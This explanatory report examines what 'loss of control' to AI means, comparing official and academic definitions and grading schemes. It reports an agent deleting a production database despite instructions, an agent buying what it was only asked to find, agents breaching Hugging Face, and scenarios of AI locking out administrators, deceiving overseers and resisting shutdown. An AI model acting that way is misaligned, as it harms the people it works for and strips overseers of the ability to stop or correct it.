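# Has humanity ceded control to AI systems? What loss of control means and how it differs from control through intermediaries

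## What it means to be in control, directly or through an intermediary

Loss of control is one of the main dangers that researchers, governments and technology companies associate with artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI in use is nothing like the machine the phrase tends to bring to mind, one that nobody can switch off. AI systems are machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. People use them to help decide many things, such as who gets a loan, which news a reader sees first and what route a driver takes. Some newer systems, called AI agents, pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. People confidently disagree about whether humanity has ceded control to AI systems, which would mean handing it over by choice, or lost it in some other way. They are often not talking about the same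 thing, because few of them say what they mean by control.

### Setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the research literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and propose a definition to address it. They consider an entity to be in control if it can "set plausibly attainable goals" and then reliably achieve them. The entity can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. An AI system could also count if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. A goal is a state of the world that the entity wants, or a set of states any one of which would satisfy it.

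Each qualification in the definition excludes some goals. Nobody is in control of travelling faster than light, because it is impossible, or of winning the lottery honestly, because nobody can do it reliably. The definition also excludes goals that will be met whatever people do, so humanity is not in control of the sunrise, even though the sun comes up every day as people would wish.

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern whether humans can still oversee an AI system. Chin and colleagues instead define control by whether people can still get what they want, and unusually, they don't specify anything people must have control *over*. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. A firm might have perfect command of its software and still lack control in this sense because it fails at everything it set out to do. People can also lose control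 without any machine gaining it. If a court receives too much AI-generated fake evidence, it becomes worse at finding out what happened, even though no AI system has taken over that job.

Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" in their definition depend on the circumstances and on whoever sets the goal. That is probably unavoidable in a definition meant to cover office heating as well as foreign policy, but it means that someone who comes to want only what a machine was going to deliver can still count as in control, because they set attainable goals and reach them every time. Asking whether the new goals still serve the person's higher ones solves part of this problem. On this view, a man who quits his job to join an extremist group after months of extreme videos has lost control even if he gets everything he now wants, so long as his new aims defeat older and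 more important ones. If the older aims have shifted too, they no longer provide a standard for judging the change.

### Four requirements

An office manager wants to keep a building within two degrees of 20°C. Chin and colleagues list four things that must be in place for her to be in control.

A person in control must be able to set the goal and to change it. The ability to change it matters a good deal. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or, if there is extreme weather at the destination, cancel the trip. If she cannot give up the original route, she misses the flight and loses the holiday.

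To control the temperature, a person needs a thermometer, something that turns its readings into commands, and a heater that responds to them. These form a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and each part can fail while the others work. Sensing failed on Air France flight 447 when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and made the speed readings unreliable, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Decision-making failed before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers correctly identified the risk that a rubber seal would fail in the cold but management launched anyway. Intervention failed at the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix when the steering column of Ayrton Senna's car broke, although he could presumably still see the bend.

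Her heating also has to be powerful enough for a blizzard, and her thermostat has to take readings often enough to respond in time. This requirement is called *requisite variety*. A controller must have enough different responses, and they must be strong and fast enough to meet the disturbances its surroundings produce.

The remaining requirement is alignment, which matters most where the system contains people with their own goals. The paper's running example is a delivery company and its drivers. The company cannot operate a driver the way a driver operates a truck, so it relies on routes, rules and bonuses to align the driver's goals with its own. These goals need to agree only where they affect the deliveries, so the driver may dislike most of the company's plans and spend his evenings learning the guitar. But if he drives over the state line and steals the load, the company has lost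 control of that load to him.

### How many responses are enough

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), who published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. In its simplest form, it says that if *D* different disturbances can occur and the regulator (whatever does the correcting) has *R* different responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *D* divided by *R*, even if the regulator always chooses the best response. For example, with eight disturbances and two responses, there are at least four different outcomes.

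The result assumes that two different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the regulator responds to both in the same way. The table below satisfies this assumption. Its letters stand for outcomes, and no letter occurs twice in the same row.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under response A | p | q | r | s | t | u | v | w |
| Outcome under response B | q | p | s | r | u | t | w | v |

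Each outcome occurs once under A and once under B, so at most two of the eight disturbances can end in the same outcome, and the regulator must allow at least four different outcomes. It can reach that minimum by answering the odd-numbered disturbances with A and the even-numbered ones with B, which leaves p, r, t and v. To end in p every time, it would need at least eight responses. It would also need to pick the right one each time, which depends on the control loop and isn't guaranteed by having more responses.

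The assumption often fails. A fuse responds to every overload in the same way, by cutting off the circuit. A single response like this can be enough when shutting everything off is an acceptable outcome, and an off switch is then very useful. It is much less useful for something people need to keep running, such as a power grid or a hospital's records, because shutting it down is one of the bad outcomes.

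Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A heater that could warm the building in a blizzard, but that somebody has set to half power to save fuel, lacks variety just as a weak heater does. Their commercial example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. An average over 2.3 million conversations mostly measures how the system handles common disturbances, so it is little evidence of whether any response remains for the rare ones.

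### In control of what, and at which level

Klarna lost some control over the quality of its customer service, but not over the company as a whole. A manager can likewise lose control of a task and keep control of the firm. Chin and colleagues conclude from such cases that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They express this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably attain it. An entity is in control of a particular goal if the function returns "yes" for that goal and some system available to the entity. It can control one goal but not another, even where one is a step towards the other. We can therefore answer whether humans are in control only after specifying which humans and which goal.

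A loss of control at a low level sometimes stays there. If a truck skids off the road, the company can send another. According to press reports cited by Chin and colleagues, an AI agent named Kiro deleted and rewrote an entire software environment at Amazon's cloud-computing business in December 2025, causing an outage of over 13 hours. This was a real loss of control, but the company survived it. Other losses spread to higher levels. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but the iceberg ruptured five. The captain lost the ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and were delayed but survived, which mattered most to them. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that human influence over the economy, culture and the state erodes step by step, is essentially a claim that many small losses could spread to higher levels in this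 way.

This definition is so broad that loss of control happens all the time. Chin and colleagues accept that it covers people missing trains and governments losing elections, and they ask of any failure whether the entity can recover from it. An example of somebody losing control of something, with an AI system involved, is therefore by itself very weak evidence about whether humanity has lost control.

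### Mediated control and influence through people

Very little of the control people have is direct. A shepherd uses a dog to move a flock, a minister runs a department through officials, and almost everyone who sends a parcel to another city relies on a carrier. *Mediated control* is this report's own term for such arrangements, since the literature has no settled one. It means that people still determine the outcome, but only through an intermediary, such as an AI system, an official or a company. How much control they have therefore depends on how well the intermediary reports to them and obeys them.

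Reporting and obeying belong to different halves of the control loop, and either can fail without the other. The thieving driver does not obey. Another driver scans each parcel's barcode at the right address, as the bonus scheme requires, but keeps the parcel. The reporting has then failed, because the company's records show every parcel as delivered. The shepherd is better placed than the company because he can see the sheep himself. When the people in charge can see the outcome only through the intermediary, they may be unable to tell good control from none.

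People use intermediaries mostly because they add variety, meaning a wider range of possible responses. A company with fifty drivers can handle far more disturbances than its owner could alone, and it benefits most when the drivers use their own judgement. Chin and colleagues point out that this conflicts with alignment, because any discretion that helps a driver cope with a closed road also gives him room to pursue something else, and rules that remove that room tend to make him less able to cope. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a related pattern, the control paradox, in which an institution has to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. Delegating to AI systems involves the same tradeoff but, like hiring a driver, is not in itself a loss of control.

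Influence can also run in the opposite direction, when an AI system operates nothing itself but its output takes effect because people adopt it, sign it or carry it out. This report calls that *influence through people* (another coinage). In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, the company's internal investigation found that somebody had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Outrage and a boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. No AI system had access to the advertising, and everything the tool contributed went through employees.

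Seven of those employees took part in a four-stage approval process. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, nobody raised the history, and the slogan seems to have been added afterwards without approval. They had *nominal control*, the formal right to decide, but they lacked, or did not use, *effective control*, the practical power to change the outcome. The two look alike from outside because an organisation chart records only the formal right. The number of signatures is also little evidence of effective control. An approver has it if she sees what she is approving, has the time and knowledge to judge it, and can make a refusal binding.

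### The cooling of Google's data centres

Google's data centres have used the same kind of machine in both roles. The computers in a data centre give off heat, and cooling them takes a good deal of electricity. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, the AI company it owns, built a system to reduce that electricity use. According to Computer Weekly, the system was a neural network (a program that learns patterns from data) trained on readings from sensors inside and outside the buildings. It predicted how conditions would affect energy use and gave the operators a list of recommendations they could carry out.

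DeepMind (2016) reported that, in a test on one live data centre, its system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent and "PUE overhead" by 15 per cent. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy that the whole site uses divided by the energy that reaches the computers. A perfect site would score 1, and the overhead is the amount above 1. The developers used further predictions to simulate each recommended action beforehand and check that it would keep the plant within its operating constraints. They also switched the recommendations on and off during the day. When they switched them off, PUE immediately returned to a higher and more erratic level. The company presented this as proof that the system worked. It also shows that people could withdraw the system at that stage with no worse consequence than a larger electricity bill.

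The network exerted its influence through people. It did much of the sensing and recommended decisions, but people had the final say and carried out the interventions. How much control this gave them depended on whether an operator could tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which is hard when the network is meant to find settings that experienced staff had missed.

Two years later, DeepMind (2018) announced that the AI system was "directly controlling data centre cooling" in more than one of Google's centres, under the operators' supervision. The system ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which helps explain why people no longer carried out each round themselves. The operators now oversaw the work instead of doing it, so their control became mediated.

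The operators gave up control of some low-level goals, such as how a particular piece of equipment was set at a particular minute. Google's higher-level goal was to keep its computers cool at low cost, and if DeepMind's account of safe and continuing savings is right, Google became better at achieving it. On Chin and colleagues' definition, its control therefore increased. This holds only if the operators supervise the system effectively, which means they can suspend it whenever they distrust it and not just watch it run. To do that, they need temperature readings that do not depend on the AI system, a plant that puts their commands ahead of the system's, and another way of running the cooling that they still know how to use.

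Temperature control is an easy task to delegate because temperature is simple to measure, everybody agrees on what it should be, and mistakes show up quickly. Screening benefit claims has none of these advantages.

The trade press is a poor guide to how much cooling AI systems run today. In its January issue, Data Centre Magazine (2026) still calls Google's programme the industry's "most visible and impactful deployment". But it attributes the 40 per cent saving to the whole global fleet, when DeepMind had claimed it for a test on a single centre, and it reports a 15 per cent cut in the PUE overhead as a 15 per cent improvement in PUE overall. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15 per cent would bring the PUE to about 1.10. Cutting the whole figure by 15 per cent would bring it to 0.95, which is impossible because a site cannot use less energy than its own computers do.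 The article is decent evidence that the industry still regards AI-run cooling as a success, but measuring the extent of AI-run cooling would require a count of sites and of the hours each spends under AI control.

### The objection that there was never any control

All this assumes that people had control in the first place, which some scholars deny. Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for forty years, says, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He thinks technology evolves, and his essay *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021) criticizes what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology is deliberately designed from the top down. Engineers supply the mutations, but their tools and the culture that receives their products determine most of what develops from them. Lee cites the French philosopher Alain, who observed that fishermen in Brittany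 copy their boats from other boats. Bad boats sink and nobody copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the fleet. By the same reasoning, teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its programmers did.

In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) doubts that there is a "we" to do the controlling, and finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd. He also thinks the steering metaphor is misleading, because each turn of the wheel changes the map. His main example is privacy laws, which were well-intentioned but have produced small print and pop-up windows, while people go on giving their privacy away. Lee adds that technology and society shape each other so much that even if every designer made ethical decisions, there would be little assurance against bad results.

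Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, go further, arguing that social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic and that outsiders can only "perturb" them, not command them. They regard control as a fantasy that is now collapsing, and would replace it with "attunement", which means intervening in ways the system's own workings can incorporate.

Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like control. Someone attuning to a system watches how it operates and shapes its conditions instead of issuing orders. The delivery company does the same with its drivers when it sets bonuses and routes. If this reliably brings about what the company wants, the company has imperfect but meaningful control. They add that people who give up the word "control" lose the means to distinguish situations that somebody can steer from those that nobody can.

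They do not answer Lee directly, but their reply applies to his argument too, and he partly concedes it. He ends by saying that people can still nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. By any ordinary standard, a crew that can reliably steer a supertanker to the harbour they have chosen is in control of the ship.

So far this argument rests on a definition, which Lee could accept while still objecting that the nudges don't reliably work on technology. That is a factual claim, and it seems to be true for some goals and not others. Lee has a strong case on online privacy, but not on the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer has been gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues cite this as a control loop working at the scale of all humanity. It worked even though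 the control was mediated at every stage, through laboratories, diplomats and chemical firms.

The objection does mean that anyone who claims people have lost control of something to AI has to show that people had it before. Recommender systems now filter much of what people read about politics, and they may well be pulling public opinion in directions that nobody chose. But gossip, party newspapers and press barons also did some of that, so the size of the loss depends on how much control the public had over its own opinions then.

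## What "loss of control" means and how the definitions differ

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, anyone who can no longer reliably reach an attainable goal has lost control of something. Most people who talk about "loss of control" in AI mean, more narrowly, that an AI system is no longer under anyone's control. Expert panels, governments and researchers have defined this narrower idea several times in recent years, and they disagree even about simple cases. If an AI agent deletes a company's records and somebody stops it after an hour, that is a loss of control under some of their definitions but not others.

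### The official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task). It defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more of these systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* begins the same way, but the second half says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

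The two wordings can give different answers. Suppose a harmful AI system had copied itself into data centres in several countries, and governments could get rid of it only by switching them all off for a month. This is arguably not a loss of control under the 2025 wording, because there is a clear path to regaining it. It is a loss under the 2026 wording, because that path is extremely costly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed that the earlier wording left such cases open. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency response, bases its classification on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That seems sensible, since governments still have a decision to make when regaining control is extremely costly but possible.

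The 2026 definition does not mention harm, although the same proposal treats it as covering only catastrophic and existential risks. A system could be impossible to bring back under control and still cause very little harm. The 2025 edition draws an analogy with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as covering the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). This definition does not depend on whether people could regain control. The Code also lists possible causes, including deception,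 self-replication and resistance to changes of goal.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, used similar language in September 2026 in its first brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". This definition also has no condition about recovery. Rival schools of thought probably don't explain the difference, since Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and is also the lead author of both editions of the Safety Report. A more likely reason is that the panel was assessing an incident that people had already stopped, and a definition that required permanence would hardly have applied to it.

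Other definitions include the consequences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models that diverge from their authorised constraints until "a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

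China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 describes a scenario instead of defining loss of control. In the English version in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself and develops self-awareness. It may then "seek external power and pose risks of competing with humanity for control". Of the official texts, this one sets by far the most demanding conditions for loss of control, and it is the only one to include self-awareness, which has no agreed test.

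Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the glossary entry, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed that a system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. These conditions match two ordinary meanings of the Chinese word, which English shares, as when a car goes out of control or a driver loses control of it. But the first condition covers every malfunction, including a spelling checker wrongly changing a name.

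### Obeying, interpreting and deciding

These definitions depend on what an AI system does with an instruction when it is working properly. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control in 2020, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates them. To illustrate them, suppose the office manager from the earlier example tells an AI system to turn the heating off at six.

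Under *explicit* control, the system follows her instruction exactly, even on a night when the pipes will freeze. Under *implicit* control, it applies some common sense and leaves enough heat on to protect the pipes. Under *intention-based* control, it works out that she wants to save money while the building is empty, so it keeps the heating on for a meeting that runs until eight. Under *delegated* control, she gives no instruction, and the system heats the building in whatever way it believes she would approve of.

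Yampolskiy thinks explicit control, in which a system follows instructions literally, is unsafe because people's instructions leave out most of what they want. He also thinks it is impossible to guarantee, since no system can fully obey the order "disobey me". He regards full delegation as a loss of control because the system then pursues its goals without waiting for human commands. Between these extremes, a system with more freedom to interpret instructions makes fewer stupid mistakes but is harder to predict.

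Yampolskiy seems to go too far on delegation. A minister who lets an official make decisions freely has delegated in Yampolskiy's sense, but she still has mediated control as long as she learns what the official does and can dismiss him. Delegation becomes dangerous when people lose the ability to withdraw it, and Yampolskiy's four types of control don't include that distinction.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. This definition takes the developer's point of view, so it applies when criminals steal a model, even if the model does everything they ask. The Safety Report's definition does not apply in that case, because it requires the system to operate outside *anyone's* control, and the thieves control it.

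They also separate control from alignment. An aligned system, one that robustly pursues what its developers intend, stays controllable. But a system with other goals may also be under control if the safeguards around it are good enough.

### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes two ways of losing control. In *active* loss, the AI system works against human oversight, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss, people stop exercising oversight or can no longer do so. According to Uuk and colleagues, passive loss might happen when competition and trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to check or intervene in.

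When mediated control decays, it becomes passive loss of control. If the operators of Google's cooling system stopped reading the temperatures and forgot how to run the plant by hand, they would lose control passively, even though the AI system had only cooled the building.

Authors who distinguish active from passive loss of control disagree about whether to include both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts "passively ceding control" as loss of control. The relevant section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind, and a footnote refers readers elsewhere for over-reliance. Uuk and colleagues leave out passive loss altogether.

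The distinction between active and passive loss of control affects how much reassurance anyone can take from the published verdicts. The 2026 edition states that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", but that sentence concerns only active loss, and the report came out in February, before the Hugging Face breach. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in models released up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This term means that evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, and it is not a probability. Their verdict covers only active loss in which a system seeks power. The 2025 edition noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study", so the lack of a warning about them offers little reassurance.

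Both active and passive loss of control can be sudden or slow, though people often assume that active loss is sudden and passive loss slow. Barrett and colleagues list both distinctions, active or passive and sudden or slow, along with a third between intentional and unintentional loss. Active loss could be slow if a system worked against its overseers for years before anyone noticed. A government could also lose control passively but quickly, giving up a whole area of administration in a single budget by dismissing the only people who understood it.

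### One system or a whole society

The EU Code's definition concerns control of *a model*. Chin and colleagues object that people can lose control of an AI system without losing the ability to shape the world as they wish, and vice versa. Writers often imply that the first loss leads to the second, but it is not always clear how.

An agent could escape its owner and spend years solving chess problems on forgotten servers. It would be outside anyone's control and perhaps impossible to find, yet nobody's life would be different. Conversely, every AI system in an economy could obey the firm that owns it, while competition forces every firm to follow its system's advice. No model would be out of control, but people could still end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as Kulveit and colleagues (2025) write in their work on gradual disempowerment, which Chin and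 colleagues discuss. A regulator who checked each model separately against the EU Code would find nothing wrong.

Judging whether humanity has ceded control therefore requires evidence about society as a whole. Evidence about a single AI system is relevant only if what happens in that system could plausibly affect control at the level of society.

### Grading a loss by severity and persistence

Some of these definitions can cover both a rude chatbot and human extinction, so Stix and colleagues proposed grading losses of control by severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people a loss affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, and it doesn't include repairing the damage already done.

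They distinguish three grades. A *deviation* does some harm and is easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can manage it, perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. One of their bounded cases is CyberChain Reaction, a published scenario in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal.

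A review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four governance definitions. Of these, 12 were specific enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded losses, such as engineered pandemics, a large war and attacks on infrastructure, and the other four were strict losses that ended in extinction. None was a deviation.

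The boundary between deviation and bounded loss lies at $1.4 billion. It comes from an American government assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

| Damage | Score |
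|---|---|
| $1 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 20 |
| $1 million | 41 |
| $1.4 billion (upper limit of deviation) | 62 |
| $30 billion (the mildest scenario plotted) | 71 |
| $550 trillion | 100 |

A logarithmic scale is a reasonable way to fit such different sums on one page, but it is easy to misread. An event with a score of 62 is about 390,000 times smaller in dollars than one with a score of 100, though the scores may make it look more than half as bad.

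A worse problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, because few of the scenarios include much detail about persistence. They argue that damage usually grows with duration, as it does in blackouts and recessions. But this gives every scenario the same score for severity and persistence, so all 12 points lie on the diagonal. The graph cannot show a mild loss that nobody can stop, such as the chess-playing agent, or a severe one that is over in minutes. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss as high severity with low persistence, which suggests that the two vary independently, but Stix and colleagues plotted a single scale with three grades.

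Money is also a doubtful measure of some losses. If officials can no longer explain or correct decisions about who receives benefits, the economic damage may be small even though the loss of control is serious. Stix and colleagues accept that the measure is imperfect and suggest that others might try health or wellbeing instead. They also left gradual disempowerment off the graph because its outcomes are too uncertain for their method, not because they had found it unlikely or mild.

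They infer from the empty lower corner that researchers don't use "loss of control" to mean everyday mishaps. The evidence for this is only moderate, because they chose works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write detailed scenarios about the future rarely include something as minor as a botched database. They present the boundaries between the three grades as only rough, but the grades are still useful as labels.

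The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a graded scale. Its Level 5 combines compromised control mechanisms and ineffective corrections with "harm at scale". Cases in which control is gone but the harm is small are also hard to place on such a scale.

### One hour of deleted records

In a hypothetical case, a furniture wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its customer database and tells it to merge duplicate entries and leave everything else alone. The agent starts deleting records. An hour later, a clerk searches for a customer, finds nothing and stops the agent by withdrawing its access. The latest backup is a week old, so the staff spend several days retyping orders, at a cost of perhaps $50,000.

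| Definition | What people must lose | Must it be hard to regain? | Is this a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's control of an AI system | Yes, no clear path | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's control of an AI system | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Human control of advanced AI | Yes, no clear path | No |
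| EU Code of Practice | Ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Yes if read literally, probably not as intended |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Ability to direct, constrain or stop a system | No | Depends on the meaning of "or" |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Control to a self-aware, power-seeking AI | Not stated | No |
| Tsinghua CISS | Intended operation, or effective oversight | No | Yes |
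| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Adequate constraint by oversight | No | Only if the result could have been catastrophic |
| Institute for Security and Technology | An operator's ability to prevent or constrain outcomes | Not stated | Probably not, since the clerk could |
| Uuk and colleagues, after Yampolskiy | Developers' ability to predict or steer | No | Possibly, but outside their study |
| Stix and colleagues | Graded by severity and persistence | Graded | No, a deviation with a score of 32 |
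| Chin and colleagues | Ability to set and reach a goal | No | Yes for the records, no for the company |

The definitions from the EU Code and the UN panel are hard to apply because "or" is ambiguous. In "cannot read or write", it means that both abilities are missing. If the panel's "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" works the same way, all three abilities must be missing, and the wholesaler did not lose control because the clerk stopped the agent. If one missing ability is enough, the hour counts as a loss of control, since the agent plainly ignored its directions. "Reliably" is also hard to apply. An agent that fails once in ten thousand tasks might be reliable, and one that fails once in ten would not be, but the clerk has seen only one failure, which is not enough to show how often the agent fails.

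Stix and colleagues discuss real cases of this sort. A coding system deleted an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They concede that the EU Code, read literally, covers both cases, but argue that its drafters cannot have meant this, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the European market. That is a good argument about the Code, but it would not apply to the UN panel's definition, which has no such condition, at least as the press release gives it.

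Li Qiang's entry for Tsinghua CISS borrows two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. A state has *overall control* if it pays for, trains or equips the group and also organises or plans its operations. It has *effective control* of a particular act only if it ordered that act, which is a narrower meaning than the practical power to change the outcome. If the same tests are applied to AI systems, the wholesaler had overall control of the agent all afternoon but no effective control of the deletions. Most companies that use agents probably want this arrangement, because an agent that needed an order for every act would save them little work.

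### Ceding, losing and seizure

To *cede* control is to hand over a decision by choice. To *lose* it is to become unable to get a result one could get before. To *seize* it is to take it against the will of those who had it. People who say humanity has "given up control to AI" often don't distinguish between these, although they have different remedies.

Ceding control is different from losing it, and either can happen without the other. A wholesaler may let an agent order her packing tape for years and lose nothing she cares about, as long as she can see the orders and take the job back whenever she likes. Chin and colleagues describe a court that loses control because it is swamped with fake evidence, though nobody decided to hand anything to a machine.

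Somebody could also cede and lose control in the same act. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a single person with a sufficiently capable AI system might instruct it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including that person's own. Some people might want to do this. One founder of modern machine learning has argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI, though there is little evidence on how many people would act on such a view.

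CyberChain Reaction, the scenario with the locked-out administrators, is an example of seizure. Barrett and colleagues report a more extreme idea from Aguirre (2025), *control inversion*, in which an AI system comes to control the people meant to control it. When an AI system seizes control, the people it displaces always lose control. But people can also seize control using an obedient AI system, and then the victims lose control to those people rather than to the AI system.

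Bales (2024), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describes three ways AI could disempower humans. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people, which fits seizure well. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, which can happen without seizure. In disenfranchisement, they play the key part in determining humanity's future, which might happen because people ceded control, lost it or had it seized from them.

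Even if ceding requires a choice, the Singapore Consensus's phrase "passively ceding control" makes sense when many small choices lead to a large loss of control. For example, a hospital might let an AI system draw up the rota, later let it order the drugs, and after some years find that nobody on the staff knows how to do either. The managers chose each step and could have reversed it at the time, but they never chose to become unable to run the hospital. In such cases, it is misleading to describe the overall loss as a decision.

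### Full loss

In this report, *full loss of control* means that nobody can redirect or stop what AI systems do in a domain that matters, and that there is no realistic way to regain control. None of the official definitions quite describes this outcome, which is what people fear when they ask whether humanity has lost control for good.

"Nobody" excludes the stolen model, because the thieves can redirect it. Full loss requires that nobody can redirect or stop the system, so an off switch that people could use without unacceptable harm is enough to prevent it. A domain matters if people depend on it for their safety, livelihood or rights, as they do on electricity, food supply, money, courts and defence. Full loss can happen in one domain and not in others. It would make sense to say that humanity as a whole had lost control only after several such losses, or after one in a domain on which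 the others depend.

A way back is realistic if people could take it in time and would accept the consequences. Suppose AI systems ran a country's payments, and replacing them would take two years during which nobody could buy food. A way back would exist, but it would not be realistic. This definition follows the 2026 Safety Report in counting cases where regaining control is extremely costly as well as those where it is impossible, but it also includes passive loss of control, which the report's section leaves aside.

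Full loss is less extreme than Stix and colleagues' strict loss because it doesn't require anyone to die. It need not even be unpleasant, since the payments could go through perfectly every day. People would still have lost control because they could not get something different if they came to want it. It is debatable whether that would be bad in itself. Barrett and colleagues cite Gomez (2025) for the view that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm whatever else follows. Nyholm (2022), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good but control over other people may be slavery.

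The words "matters" and "realistic" in the definition require judgement, and reasonable people will apply them differently. A numerical threshold would only hide that judgement, much as the $1.4 billion figure does.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a chatbot that gives advice, a tax office's risk model and a swarm of hacking agents, though these systems have little in common technically. The wholesaler's answers illustrate the questions.

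1. **Who sets the goal?** This comes from Chin and colleagues, for whom control begins with setting goals and being able to change them. The wholesaler's owner set the goal of merging duplicates. The agent did something else, but the owner could still decide what she wanted.

2. **Who can see what the system does?** This is the sensing part of Chin and colleagues' control loop. For an hour nobody at the wholesaler could see the deletions, or at least nobody looked, and the clerk found out by accident.

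3. **Who can stop it?** Both sets of authors contribute to this question. Chin and colleagues include intervention in the loop, and Stix and colleagues' persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Here one clerk could stop the agent by withdrawing its access.

4. **Can its effects be undone?** This starts from Stix and colleagues but goes further than they do, since their persistence covers only the dominoes that are still falling. Chin and colleagues ask the related question of whether whoever lost control can recover. The wholesaler could restore everything except a week of orders, which the staff had to retype.

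5. **Could people manage without it?** This comes from Chin and colleagues, who warn that people lose skills after long reliance on AI and that firms dismiss staff in the false belief that it can replace them. The wholesaler could manage, because its clerks had merged duplicates by hand until that spring. Ten years later they might not remember how.

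## Advice followed by individuals: a study of 1.5 million chatbot conversations

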